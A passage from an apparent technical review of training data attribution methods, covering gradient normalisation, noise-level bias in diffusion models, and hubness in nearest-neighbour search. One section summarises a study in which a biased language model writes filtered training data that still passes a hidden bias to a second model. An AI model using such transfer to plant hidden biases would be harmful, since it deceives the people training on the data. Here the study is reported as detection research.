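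Bacha and George (2025) show in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that θ-relative influence ranks images in the same order as the plain gradient cosine when the damping is much larger than the curvature, because the damped H is then close to a multiple of the identity. They used the cosine with an image classifier after influence functions kept returning outliers and high-loss images. They compared the methods only with example lists, so they didn't measure how much overlap switching to the cosine removed.

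A gradient's overall length also doesn't show how much layers differ. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's attack experiments, the first and last layers contained about 0.04% of the network's weights but contributed more than half of the gradient's length. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore tried normalising each layer separately, which worked best on ordinary data except when they removed a large share of the training set.

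The choice of network may affect which images have large gradients. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. In the networks that used it, mislabelled images had larger gradients than correctly labelled images, and larger gradients than mislabelled images had in the networks without it.

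Attribution methods for diffusion models differ in whether and how they normalise gradients. DAS normalises the compressed gradient at each noise level, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which attributes individual concepts in a generated image, does much the same. D-TRAK uses gradients at their original length. TID normalises within each layer. It also avoids the main source of the low-loss penalty by using the gradient of the network's summed output, which doesn't contain the prediction error. The derivation produces a separate factor for that error, but Liu and colleagues dropped it after finding that it barely changed the ranking. This suggests that differences in how well the model fits each image matter less in diffusion models than in classifiers, at least once the gradients are normalised.

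### What normalisation loses

The length of a gradient carries some information about influence. An image with a long gradient pushes the weights further in a training step, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn against concluding that large gradients are unimportant. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so a well-aligned image scores high even if it barely changed the model. The score therefore doesn't estimate how much the output's loss would change if the image were absent, which is how the counterfactual definition measures influence. Someone who wants to know which images to delete, or whose work the model most depended on, may need to take gradient length into account.

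Many networks train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of recent gradients, so the raw gradient isn't the update the model receives. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients as three separate representations of a training example, all taken from earlier attribution work on language models.

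For diffusion models, there is little sign that dividing by length makes simple gradient scores more accurate. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summed attribution scores could predict the losses of models trained on random halves of the data. For generated faces, the rank correlation was 3.8% with the dot product and 3.9% with the cosine. TracInCP reached 5.2% and GAS 4.7%, a difference within the margin of error. D-TRAK, which doesn't normalise, reached 16.8%. These results are weak evidence about overlap, because the test sums scores over half the training set and is a poor guide to the top of each list. But they do show that dividing by length can't make a score accurate when the gradients' directions carry little information.

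Normalising the gradients of a finished model has another limit. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, study how to condense text datasets and describe a "hard-sample bias" in self-influence, the quantity under the square root in ℓ-relative influence. Suppose clean examples have gradients no longer than a, and noisy ones have gradients at least as long as b. The average self-influence of the noisy examples must then exceed that of the clean ones by at least:

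(b² − κ · a²) / (largest curvature)

Here κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The bound guarantees a bias only if b/a is greater than √κ. Vo and colleagues consider this a mild condition, but if κ were a million, the noisy gradients would have to be more than a thousand times as long.

They argue that a method has to combine gradients from the whole of training, because the clean examples' gradients have almost vanished by the end and no rescaling at that point can correct the bias. Their argument is about weighting examples by self-influence. It doesn't rule out a cosine ranking, which uses only a gradient's direction, because even a tiny gradient has one. But the direction at the end of training may be a poor guide to how the image shaped the weights earlier, which is a good reason to prefer methods like GAS that use several points in training.

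Overlap can also come from the directions of the gradients. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in language models by cosine, which ignores length. They put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured text. Gradients for questions from different benchmarks in the same format had an average cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients for questions from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a cosine near zero.

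A cosine-based list for one of these questions would therefore tend to contain examples with the same answer format, whatever their subject. Image generators could have a similar problem if a plain background or a centred object affected the gradient's direction more than the subject did. The lists for a generated truck and a generated frog, both on white backgrounds, might then share many training images, even if every gradient had the same length.

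## Noise levels as a source of false influence

A training image has a single gradient in a classifier with fixed weights, but in a diffusion model its gradient depends on the noise level and the random noise added to the image. Gradients are much larger at some noise levels than at others. If an attribution method uses only one noise level for each training image, an image can rank highly because it was assigned a level where gradients are large.

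### Diffusion-TracIn

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* demonstrates the problem in Diffusion-TracIn, an adaptation of TracIn. Each gradient product in TracIn's sum approximates the effect of one training step. A step on image i moves the weights by −η · g(i), where η is the step size, so the loss on the output changes by about −η · g(output)ᵀg(i).

Like TracInCP, Diffusion-TracIn uses only a few saved copies of the model, usually between 3 and 20. For each copy, it works as follows:

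1. Compute the output's gradient at many noise levels and average the results. The paper used 50 evenly spaced levels, which took about a twentieth of the time needed for all 1,000 and gave almost the same ranking.
2. Compute the training image's gradient at a single noise level, with a single field of noise. These are the ones that the training program drew for the image at that point in training.
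3. Take the inner product of the two gradients and multiply it by the step size.

The final score adds up the results for all the copies:

score of image i = Σ η · (average over t of g(output, t))ᵀ · g(i, tᵢ)

Here t is a noise level and tᵢ is the level drawn for image i, which usually differs from one copy to the next.

Using tᵢ matches what happened in training, because that gradient moved the weights. But a few saved copies must represent the whole run. Suppose gradients have length 10 at one noise level in twenty and length 1 at the others, and the training images are otherwise alike. With ten saved copies, about 60% of the images never get a noise level with long gradients, and their gradient lengths add up to 10. About 31% get one such level and reach 19. The other 9% get at least two and reach 28 or more, so their scores can be nearly three times as large as those of the first group.

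Over a complete run this luck would largely even out. If training went through the dataset 200 times, each image would get 200 noise levels, and the standard deviation of the total length would be about 10% of the mean, compared with 43% for ten copies. An image that got a level with long gradients did move the weights further in that step, but the sum leaves out the other 190 or so steps that used the same image. Retraining with a new random seed would also give the long gradients to different images.

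An image with a long gradient reaches most lists only if that gradient also has something in common with most outputs' gradients, and the noise level probably creates this similarity too. The noise levels with the longest gradients dominate the output's average, so a training image that drew one of those levels is compared mostly with output gradients from similar levels. If gradients at the same noise level share a component regardless of what the image shows, the product will tend to be positive for both a truck and a frog. The paper did not measure such a component, but it found that an image with a noise level near the maximum was often among the most influential for most outputs, even when it drew that level at only one saved copy.

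### Evidence from ArtBench-2

The main measurements come from a model trained on ArtBench-2, which has 10,000 artworks in two styles, post-impressionism and ukiyo-e. For 2,000 randomly chosen training images, gradient length rose with the noise level and peaked towards the noisy end. The images with the longest and shortest gradients had no unusual visual features. The gradient length of a single image followed the same curve across all noise levels.

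They then took 50 random images and found the noise level at which each one's gradient was longest. At one saved copy of the model, they compared the distance between that peak and the level drawn in training with the image's rank by gradient length among all 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.7, and an image ranked about six places lower for each additional noise level of distance from the peak.

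In another experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the noise level. They picked 500 training images whose scores for one output were close to zero and recalculated the scores at each image's peak level. The images rose an average of 4,287 places in the ranking by absolute score.

This number is weaker evidence than it looks, because an image with a score near zero can do little but rise. If the 500 images had the smallest scores, giving them random new ones would have lifted them by about 4,750 places. Changing the noise level also changes the gradient's direction, which could reshuffle the ranking even if its length stayed the same. The paper reports no control that moved the images to some other random level. The experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on the noise level, but the correlation of 0.7 is better evidence that gradient length varies with it.

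The resulting lists included some unlikely images. For a model trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, Diffusion-TracIn listed a photograph of a nail on a white background as a leading source of generated images of both a red building and a bottle. In ArtBench-2, one image appeared on many lists because of a single saved copy of the model, for which the noise level sampled for that image was close to its peak.

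### Planes and zeros

One test used a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and 200 handwritten zeros from MNIST. A good method should trace each generated image to training images of the same kind. Diffusion-TracIn did this for generated zeros, but it often ranked training zeros among the most influential images for generated planes. It ranked largely the same zeros highly for different planes, and the same zero came first for both of the generated planes shown in the paper.

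The training set is 96% planes and 4% zeros, so 200 images picked at random would include about eight zeros. Among Diffusion-TracIn's 200 most influential images for a plane, only 84% were planes, and a typical list included about 32 zeros.

Zeros are outliers in this dataset and would have long gradients anyway. The zeros that Diffusion-TracIn identified as influential had also been assigned noise levels at or very near those where their gradients peak, which made their gradients even longer. The test therefore can't separate the effect of unusual images from the effect of noise levels.

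A common check on attribution methods doesn't detect a bias towards long gradients. It tests whether outliers have high self-influence, meaning that training on them greatly reduces their own loss. Diffusion-TracIn passed this check, since 88% of the 200 images with the highest self-influence were zeros, which were the outliers. Long gradients help a method find outliers, so a method biased towards them can still pass.

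### Diffusion-ReTrac

The paper's remedy, Diffusion-ReTrac, scales the training image's gradient and the output's gradient at each noise level to length 1 before averaging. For each saved copy, the score is then the average cosine between the training gradient and the output's gradients at the different noise levels. GAS uses the same idea, and *RelatIF* makes a similar correction for classifiers, but Diffusion-ReTrac also gives the output's noise levels equal weight.

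In the test with planes and zeros, the share of planes among the 200 top-ranked training images for a generated plane rose from 84% to 95%. Most of the zeros wrongly ranked as influential were therefore removed, but the share of planes was still no better than the 96% expected from random lists.

The paper also reports the proportion of distinct training images across the lists generated for 16 test images on each of four datasets, which is the same measure as Top-K Cardinality. The table adds the values expected for random lists.

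| Dataset | List length | Diffusion-TracIn | Diffusion-ReTrac | Random lists (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (100,000 images) | 10 | 0.313 | 0.956 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 100 | 0.269 | 0.876 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 0.586 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100 | 0.439 | 0.823 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.725 | 0.856 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.636 | 0.768 | 0.99 |
| ArtBench-2 | 10 | 0.293 | 0.812 | 0.99 |
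| ArtBench-2 | 100 | 0.248 | 0.605 | 0.93 |

For CelebA, the number of distinct photographs across the 16 top-10 lists rose from about 50 to about 153, out of a possible 160. The improvement was smallest on CIFAR-10, where Diffusion-TracIn's lists already overlapped the least.

On ArtBench-2, much of the overlap remained after normalisation. The 16 top-100 lists contained about 970 distinct images, up from about 400 before normalisation, but random lists would be expected to contain 1,485. Style alone doesn't account for the gap, although artworks in the same style could reasonably share some training images. If eight outputs were in each of the two styles and each list were drawn at random from the 5,000 training images in the matching style, the lists would still be expected to contain about 1,490 distinct images. If all 16 outputs were in one style, the expected number would be about 1,380.

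The remaining overlap may be partly real influence, but some of it may still come from the noise levels, because Diffusion-ReTrac removes only their effect on gradient length. Each training image has one randomly drawn noise level at each saved copy of the model, and that level is reused for every output. Gradients at some levels may point closer to the output's average gradient, which would give the images with those levels an advantage for every output.

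The paper did not retrain models without the listed images, so its results show that normalisation made the lists more specific, but not that it made them more accurate. Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of loss-prediction test as Zhao and colleagues and also found little difference in accuracy between TracInCP and GAS. On generated images from their own two-style subset of ArtBench, with 100 noise levels, the rank correlations were 13.9% for TracInCP and 14.3% for GAS. On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, they were 3.7% and 3.3%. Both methods used many noise levels for every training image, which left little chance variation for normalisation to correct.

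### Keeping some of the length

Scaling every gradient to length 1 also discards differences that belong to the images themselves. The Diffusion-ReTrac paper tried to preserve these with a method it calls guided normalisation, which computes every training image's gradient at one fixed noise level, such as the one where gradients are longest. Because the noise level is the same for all images, any differences in length must come from the images. The method then rescales the gradients used for scoring to reflect those differences. The image with the longest gradient at the fixed level keeps its full length, the one with the shortest is scaled to a fraction λ of that length, and the rest fall in between. Setting λ to 1 would make all the lengths equal, as in Diffusion-ReTrac.

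Guided normalisation repeated fewer images across its lists than Diffusion-TracIn but more than Diffusion-ReTrac. The outlying zeros, which have naturally long gradients, could again appear as sources of planes. Full normalisation made the opposite error, ranking some similar-looking planes among the top images for a generated zero. The researchers saw no convincing benefit from guided normalisation and kept the simpler method.

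### Whether gradients always peak at high noise

Besides the ArtBench-2 model, the researchers examined models trained on Tiny ImageNet and CelebA and a published Google model trained on CIFAR-10. Each had a range of noise levels with much longer gradients, but the peak wasn't always in the same place. The pattern also faded as training converged. The researchers suggest that it reflects what the model is learning at each stage, since it learns overall structure at high noise levels and detail at low ones, but they have no theory to explain it.

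*Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-centric Perspective* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the opposite pattern, in which gradients at high noise are shorter and agree less between images. When an image is almost pure noise, the network can predict the noise by doing little more than copying its input, whatever the original image was. The prediction error is then small, which by itself would make the gradient short. The ArtBench-2 measurements contradict this for at least one model, presumably because the prediction is also more sensitive to the weights at high noise.

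*Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) found roughly constant gradient lengths across noise levels in its attribution experiments. It measured these lengths to identify levels worth sampling more often, since those with long gradients contribute most to random error, and in this case it settled on sampling all levels equally. In another of its applications, most of the variation in gradient length came from the weight that the loss gives to each noise level. Two models trained on the same images could therefore have different biases if their losses weight the noise levels differently. Anyone applying a gradient-based method to a new model would first need to plot gradient length against noise level.

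### Averaging over noise levels

Testing every training image at the same set of noise levels largely prevents an image from ranking highly just because it was randomly assigned a favourable level. D-TRAK and DAS do this by averaging each training image's gradient over many levels, typically 10 to 100. The levels with the largest gradients can still dominate each image's average.

For this reason, Lin and colleagues propose a normalised version of DAS. Before averaging, it divides an image's gradient at each noise level by the square root of the sum of that image's squared gradients over all levels. Read literally, this formula uses the same divisor at every level, so it evens out differences between images, but a level with gradients ten times as long still counts ten times as much. When Liu and colleagues ran DAS for their comparison, they gave the levels equal weight by scaling the projected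 gradient at each level to length 1.

Normalisation made little difference to the accuracy of DAS in Lin and colleagues' own tests, and they left it out of their main results. On generated images from the two-class subset of CIFAR-10, it raised the rank correlation from 20.0% to 21.2% with ten noise levels, and from 29.58% to 29.60% with a hundred. Increasing the number of noise levels from ten to a hundred helped far more.

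### The same noise for every image

Even when scores are averaged over the same noise levels, they can differ by chance, because each image usually gets its own random noise field. To remove this difference, Liu and colleagues' method, TID, draws one noise field for each of 32 levels and adds it to every training and generated image. It compares the gradients of the generated image and the training image at each level, then averages the comparisons over levels. As a result, any difference between two training images' scores must come from the images. *Concept-TRAK* avoids random noise by running a deterministic sampler in reverse to turn each clean training image into a noisy one.

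TID also normalises within each layer. For a simple layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, one for the signals entering the layer and one for how the network's output depends on the signals leaving it. TID scales both to length 1. Liu and colleagues warn that gradients at high noise can dominate the total without this step.

They also drop a weight that their derivation assigns to each noise level. For the EDM models they tested, this weight is 1/σ⁴, where σ is the amount of noise and ranges from 0.002 to 80. The weight at the lowest level would be about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ times the weight at the highest. Leaving it out is sensible in practice, but the final score then no longer estimates the quantity the derivation began with.

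Liu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 by changing one at a time and repeating the retraining test:

| Version of TID | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.835 | |
| Separate random noise for each image | 0.758 | −9.2% |
| Gradient lengths kept | 0.783 | −6.2% |
| Gradient of the loss instead of the summed output | 0.757 | −9.3% |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the percentages understate the effects. Using separate noise removed about 23% of the method's advantage over random selection, and keeping the gradient lengths removed about 16%. The ranking of these effects is uncertain, because the complete method's standard error is 0.027 and the paper gives none for the altered versions. Still, the separate-noise result supports the idea that gradients contain a component that depends on the noise and not on the image. Normalising can't remove such a component, because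 the component affects the gradient's direction.

Sharing noise makes TID slower than DAS for each new output. TID has to match gradients at each noise level, and storing them all for CIFAR-10 would take about a petabyte, compared with a few gigabytes for the averaged gradients in DAS. TID therefore recomputes its gradients for each new batch of outputs.

These ablations measured accuracy only. For overlap, the table shows the number of distinct images on the 20 lists in Liu and colleagues' retraining test, as a percentage of the count for random lists:

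| Method | Gradient lengths | Noise | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | kept | separate | 94% | 84% | 89% |
| DAS | normalised at each level | separate | 83% | 86% | 97% |
| TID | normalised in each layer | shared | 93% | 86% | 95% |

On CIFAR-10, D-TRAK has the most distinct images and DAS has the fewest. If long gradients were the main cause of overlap in these methods, D-TRAK should have the fewest in every case. The three methods differ in several other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, but that effect can't be large enough to outweigh the other differences consistently.

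By the same measure, Diffusion-TracIn's top-100 lists on ArtBench-2 reached 27% of the random count, and Diffusion-ReTrac's reached 65%. The comparison is rough because the datasets, models and list lengths differed, but it suggests that using many noise levels for each training image prevents more overlap than normalising a gradient from a single noise level.

### Clip length in video models

Video generators have the same problem with noise levels and an additional one with length. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the training clips that most affect motion in generated videos. To save computation, it used a single noise level, number 751 out of 1,000, and the same field of noise for every clip. This kept random draws from favoring any clip, but it made the ranking depend on the chosen level. The ranking's rank correlation with one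 based on ten levels was 0.66.

Longer clips also scored higher. Before correction, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with clip length, so the top clips for a query about floating objects had no visible theme. Wu and colleagues describe two corrections. The first divides each gradient by the number of frames, but this has no effect because their method later scales every gradient to norm 1. The improvement must therefore come from the second, which converts every clip to 81 frames before computing the gradient. This reduced the correlation with clip length by 54%, and the top clips for the same query then showed waves, surfing and floating objects.

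A bias like this would be especially harmful in their next step, which looks for clips shared between lists. They took 50 query videos covering ten kinds of motion, such as rolling and bouncing, and gave each training clip one vote for every query for which it ranked highly. They then fine-tuned the generator on the 10% of clips with the most votes. If long clips scored higher for every query, they would get the most votes regardless of what they showed.

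After fine-tuning on the clips selected with the corrected scores, the smaller of the two main models scored 47.6% on a standard measure of how much movement its videos contain. It scored 41.3% after fine-tuning on a random 10% of the clips and 42.0% after fine-tuning on the full set. At least some of the clips shared between lists therefore had a real effect on many kinds of motion.

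## Hubs in image similarity search

Similarity-based attribution uses neither gradients nor noise levels, but its lists of top-ranked training images also overlap. It ranks training images by the cosine similarity between their CLIP or DINO vectors and the output's. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so an image can't appear on many lists just because its vector is long. Yet in Liu and colleagues' retraining test, CLIP's lists contained fewer distinct images than any other method's on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. They attributed this to "visually central samples shared across queries", but did not test the explanation.

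Research on nearest-neighbour search has found that in high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, including points they have little in common with. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software toolkit for finding and reducing hubs, mentions odd music recommendations as one result of hubs.

### Hubs and dimension

Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points at a time and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts rose steeply with the number of dimensions:

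| Dimensions | Uniformly distributed points | Normally distributed points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 |

In three dimensions, the counts looked like those of random lists, but in 100 dimensions a few points were neighbours of hundreds of others. The counts always add up to k times the number of lists, so hubs always leave other points with few appearances or none. In a royalty scheme, the creators of those rarely listed images would lose what the creators of the hubs gained.

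The same researchers examined 50 real datasets, including medical measurements, gene activity and text. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the data vary. To check the role of intrinsic dimension, they shuffled the values within each column of a dataset. This destroys the relationships between columns, which raises the intrinsic dimension without changing the number of columns. In one set of handwritten digits with 216 columns and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5.

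In most of the real datasets, hubs were near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of all the data. If image vectors form separate clusters for trucks and frogs, a hub in the truck cluster would be on the lists of many generated trucks but few generated frogs. These hubs explain overlap between similar outputs better than between dissimilar ones.

### Why central images are favoured

Let q be the vector of a random output, μ the average of such vectors, and z the vector of one training image. Splitting q − z into (q − μ) − (z − μ) and squaring gives three terms:

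‖q − z‖² = ‖q − μ‖² − 2(q − μ)ᵀ(z − μ) + ‖z − μ‖²

The middle term averages to zero over outputs, because q − μ does. The average of the first term is a constant V, which is the same for every training image. So:

average squared distance from z to an output = V + ‖z − μ‖²

Training images near the average output are therefore closer to outputs in general. This is true in any number of dimensions, so it doesn't by itself explain why hubs appear only in high-dimensional spaces.

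Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, put a number on the advantage. Suppose the training vectors have d independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and variance s², and the outputs also have mean zero. The squared distance of a training vector from the centre then has a standard deviation of s²√(2d). If one vector is γ standard deviations more central than another, its average squared distance to an output is smaller by:

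γ · s² · √(2d)

This gap grows with d, but the spread of distances from one output to the training images grows at the same rate. Two other changes make the gap matter more.

The most central points stand out more in high dimensions. In three dimensions, even a point exactly at the centre is only 1.2 standard deviations more central than average, because squared distance from the centre can't fall below zero. In 768 dimensions, a common size for image vectors, the most central of 50,000 points is nearly four standard deviations more central than average.

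The other is that close matches disappear. In three dimensions, an output usually has some training points very close to it, and a point in the middle of the data is farther away than they are. For normally distributed data in d dimensions, the squared distances from a typical output have a standard deviation of about 1.2/√d times their mean, which is 71% for three dimensions and 4% for 768. When every training image is almost equally far away, an image only has to be slightly closer than the others to get onto a list of nearest neighbors.

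Together these effects can be large. If the outputs followed the same normal distribution as 50,000 training images in 768 dimensions, and each list held 2% of the training set, the most central training image would be on about 60% of the lists. The term ‖z − μ‖² acts like the common term in the additive model of attribution scores. In this example it accounts for a third of the variance in squared distance, which gives an average overlap of about 9% between two lists.

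Real image vectors have a lower intrinsic dimension than this, and attribution methods compare them by cosine, which changes the calculation.

### Cosine similarity and real image vectors

When all vectors are scaled to length 1, the average cosine between training image z and a random output is μᵀz, where μ is the mean of the output vectors. If the output vectors point equally in all directions, μ is zero and no training image has an advantage. If they point more in one direction, training images that point the same way have a higher average cosine.

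Random normal data are the ideal case for cosine because their directions are spread evenly. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports simulations in which scaling such data to unit length cut the skewness at the highest dimension tested from 11.6 to 0.4. Radovanović and colleagues also found that cosine distance avoided hubs in normal data, but they did not expect this in most practical settings. Three of their text datasets had a skewness between 2 and 9 with cosine distance.

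The best evidence for hubs in image networks comes from *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), which studies how to judge the realism of generated images. It found hubs in the vector spaces of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two recent versions of DINO. One generated picture of a bedroom was in the neighbourhoods of 64 real photographs. Hubs can therefore occur when real and generated images are compared in these spaces. But attribution searches in the other direction, from a generated image to training images, so this result doesn't show how many lists of influential images a single training image would appear in.

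Following earlier work, Salvy and colleagues attribute hubs to density gradients. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, so points in the densest regions become neighbours of many others. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no denser direction and produce no hubs, in any number of dimensions. On this account, enlarging the training set or removing the current hubs would not solve the problem, because the next most central images would take their place.

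### Whether gradients have hubs

A gradient method that ranks by cosine is also a nearest-neighbour search, with gradients as the vectors. If the scores are inner products, a training image's average score across outputs is the inner product of its gradient and the outputs' average gradient. Hubs can therefore arise when the outputs' gradients share a direction. Kim and colleagues found a shared direction in language-model gradients for questions with the same answer format. TRAK and related methods use random projection to reduce the number of dimensions in gradients, but this is unlikely to remove such hubs because it is designed to preserve the inner products used for ranking.

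The curvature correction may help. TID multiplies by the inverse of G, the average of g·gᵀ over training images. If the outputs' average gradient ḡ is close to that of the training images, G can be split into the gradients' covariance C and the term ḡ·ḡᵀ. The average score of training image i is then:

ḡᵀG⁻¹g(i) = ḡᵀC⁻¹g(i) / (1 + ḡᵀC⁻¹ḡ)

A stronger shared direction makes the denominator larger, so the correction partly cancels that direction's effect. This only roughly describes TID, which approximates G layer by layer and squares the products.

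Liu and colleagues report how many distinct images the lists contain but not how often each one appears, so their results don't settle whether gradient methods have hubs.

### Correcting for hubs

Centring removes the advantage directly. For each training image, it subtracts the average similarity to a set of reference outputs q′:

centred score = cos(q, z) − average of cos(q′, z)

With unit-length vectors this equals (q − μ)ᵀz, where μ is the average of the reference outputs. Each training image's score then averages zero over those outputs. Subtracting μ from all the vectors before taking inner products gives the same ranking.

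Because centring uses one average for all outputs, it can miss hubs at the centres of separate clusters. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which comes from work on matching words between languages, uses local averages instead:

CSLS(q, z) = 2cos(q, z) − r(q) − r(z)

Here r(z) is the average cosine between training image z and its K nearest outputs in a reference set, and r(q) is the average cosine between the output and its K nearest training images. For a single output, r(q) is the same for every training image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose photograph P has a cosine of 0.80 with a generated truck and photograph Q has 0.76, but r is 0.78 for P and 0.60 for Q. Without r(q), P scores 1.60 − 0.78 = 0.82 and Q scores 1.52 − 0.60 = 0.92, so Q now ranks first.

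Mutual proximity asks whether two images are close by both of their standards. If D(q) is the distance from q to a random image and D(z) the distance from z to a random image, a common version treats the two as independent:

MP(q, z) = P(D(q) > distance from q to z) · P(D(z) > distance from q to z)

Suppose P is closer to the generated truck than 99% of images are. But P is a hub, and 40% of images are closer to P than the truck is, so P scores 0.99 · 0.60 = 0.59. If Q is closer to the truck than 97% of images are, and only 5% of images are closer to Q than the truck is, Q scores 0.97 · 0.95 = 0.92.

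Salvy and colleagues compared several corrections on 17 combinations of datasets and image networks. The most effective in every case was an older method from image retrieval, the iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (ICDM). It repeatedly rescales the distance between images i and j:

new distance = old distance · m̄ / √(mᵢ · mⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the average distance from image i to its nearest neighbours, and m̄ is the mean of these averages over all images. Each round moves images in crowded regions further away and isolated ones closer, until all the averages are nearly equal. One could compute the factors for the training images once and reuse them for every output. Salvy and colleagues adapted the method to generated images. With their version, the bedroom hub appeared in only four neighbourhoods instead of 64, and the four remaining photographs resembled it more than the original 64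 did on average.

### A correction that depends on its reference set

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tested centring on a task with a known answer. A language model with a hidden bias, for example in favour of Catholicism or New York City, writes a training set, and a filter removes every explicit mention of the subject. A second model trained on this text can still pick up the bias. Jürß and Liò turned each answer into a vector, subtracted the vectors of answers from unbiased models, and averaged the results into a signature for the dataset. They then looked for the words closest to this signature.

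Some words were close to the signatures of many datasets, whatever the bias. For a word a and a dataset D, they therefore used:

corrected similarity = cos(D, a) − average of cos(D′, a) over reference datasets D′

A bias counted as detected if any of the 20 closest words was related to it. The summary measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The results below are for Sentence-BERT vectors and a vocabulary from Wikidata.

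| Unbiased answers from | Centring | Biases detected | False detections | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | no | 90% | 26% | 0.52 |
| The same model | yes | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Other models | no | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |
| Other models | yes | 25% | 2% | 0.37 |

Centring worked very well when the model that wrote the dataset was known and the reference datasets included some of its work. When the model was unknown, the reference datasets came only from other models but still contained the target bias. Subtracting their average therefore removed part of the signal and left the unknown model's style in place. This reduced false detections but also eliminated more than half of the correct ones.

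An attribution method could fail in the same way. If most of the reference outputs are trucks, centring lowers the scores of truck photographs, even for a generated truck that depended on them.

### Typical images that matter

None of these corrections accounts for why a training image is similar to many outputs. A clear, ordinary photograph of a truck may be central because it resembles most trucks, and that resemblance may also have helped the model learn what trucks look like. CSLS would lower its score for every generated truck. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) makes a related distinction in language models between hubs that are a nuisance and hubs that are common tokens suited to the context.

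Corrections can also promote the wrong images. An isolated photograph has a low r(z), so CSLS subtracts little from its score, and ICDM brings it closer to everything. Outliers might then replace some hubs. Salvy and colleagues found that their correction worked only with measures of realism that are robust to outliers among the real images.

The correction improved agreement with people's judgements of which images looked real, but this is only weak evidence about attribution, because realism is different from influence. A better test would retrain the model twice for each output, once without the images on the original list and once without those on the corrected list. If leaving out the corrected list's images changes the output less, the correction has removed images that influenced the output.

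### Vectors trained to copy influence

Newer methods keep the fast search but train the vectors to reproduce the scores of a slower attribution method, called the teacher. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher based on unlearning, according to Liu and colleagues. The teacher scores a fixed collection of image pairs in advance, and a separate image network learns to predict those scores.

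Liu and colleagues' own version, TIDE, uses a small network with 3.2 million weights to turn the diffusion model's internal activations into a vector of 768 numbers. During training, the teacher, TID, ranks the images in each batch by their influence on one another, and the network learns to reproduce that ranking using the cosine similarity between its vectors. Training penalizes mistakes near the top of the ranking most heavily. After 4 to 10 hours of preparation, TIDE can attribute an output in milliseconds.

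TIDE's rankings for generated images had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with TID's. In the retraining test, its AUC was 0.858 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than its teacher's, and 0.850 on ArtBench-10 and 0.748 on MS COCO, both slightly worse.

Its lists contained 95%, 89% and 94% as many distinct images as random lists, close to TID's figures. DINO's vectors also have 768 numbers, but its lists contained only 83% as many on CIFAR-10. So a nearest-neighbour search in 768 dimensions doesn't have to produce much overlap, and the difference must come largely from what the vectors encode. TIDE also averages its cosines over 32 noise levels, which may even out some accidental similarities.

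Training on a teacher's rankings doesn't remove the teacher's hubs. If TID ranks one training image highly for every other image, TIDE has to do the same to match it. Other images may have the opposite problem and rarely be credited. In Liu and colleagues' example rankings, which cover one output per dataset, both methods put images with little visual detail at the bottom, such as sparse line drawings, isolated objects on white backgrounds and dim night scenes. If that holds for most outputs, the creators of such images would seldom be credited.

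### Matching patches

Zhao and colleagues copy a different signal in their method, NDA, which needs no access to the diffusion model. NDA starts from the ideal denoiser for a finite training set, which predicts a weighted average of the training images. Each training image's weight is the probability that the noisy image came from it. A network that followed this rule exactly could only reproduce its training set. NDA therefore uses a later theory in which the network processes only a small patch at a time and treats all positions alike, so one output can combine patches from many images.

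For a noisy patch p of the output, the weight of training patch u is:

exp(−‖p − √a · u‖² / (2(1 − a))) / (the same expression summed over all training patches)

The number a sets how much of the image remains at a given noise level. NDA adds up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches in each training image, sums over all positions in the output, and averages over five low to medium noise levels. The patches are 3 to 21 pixels wide, and NDA also compares them at half resolution.

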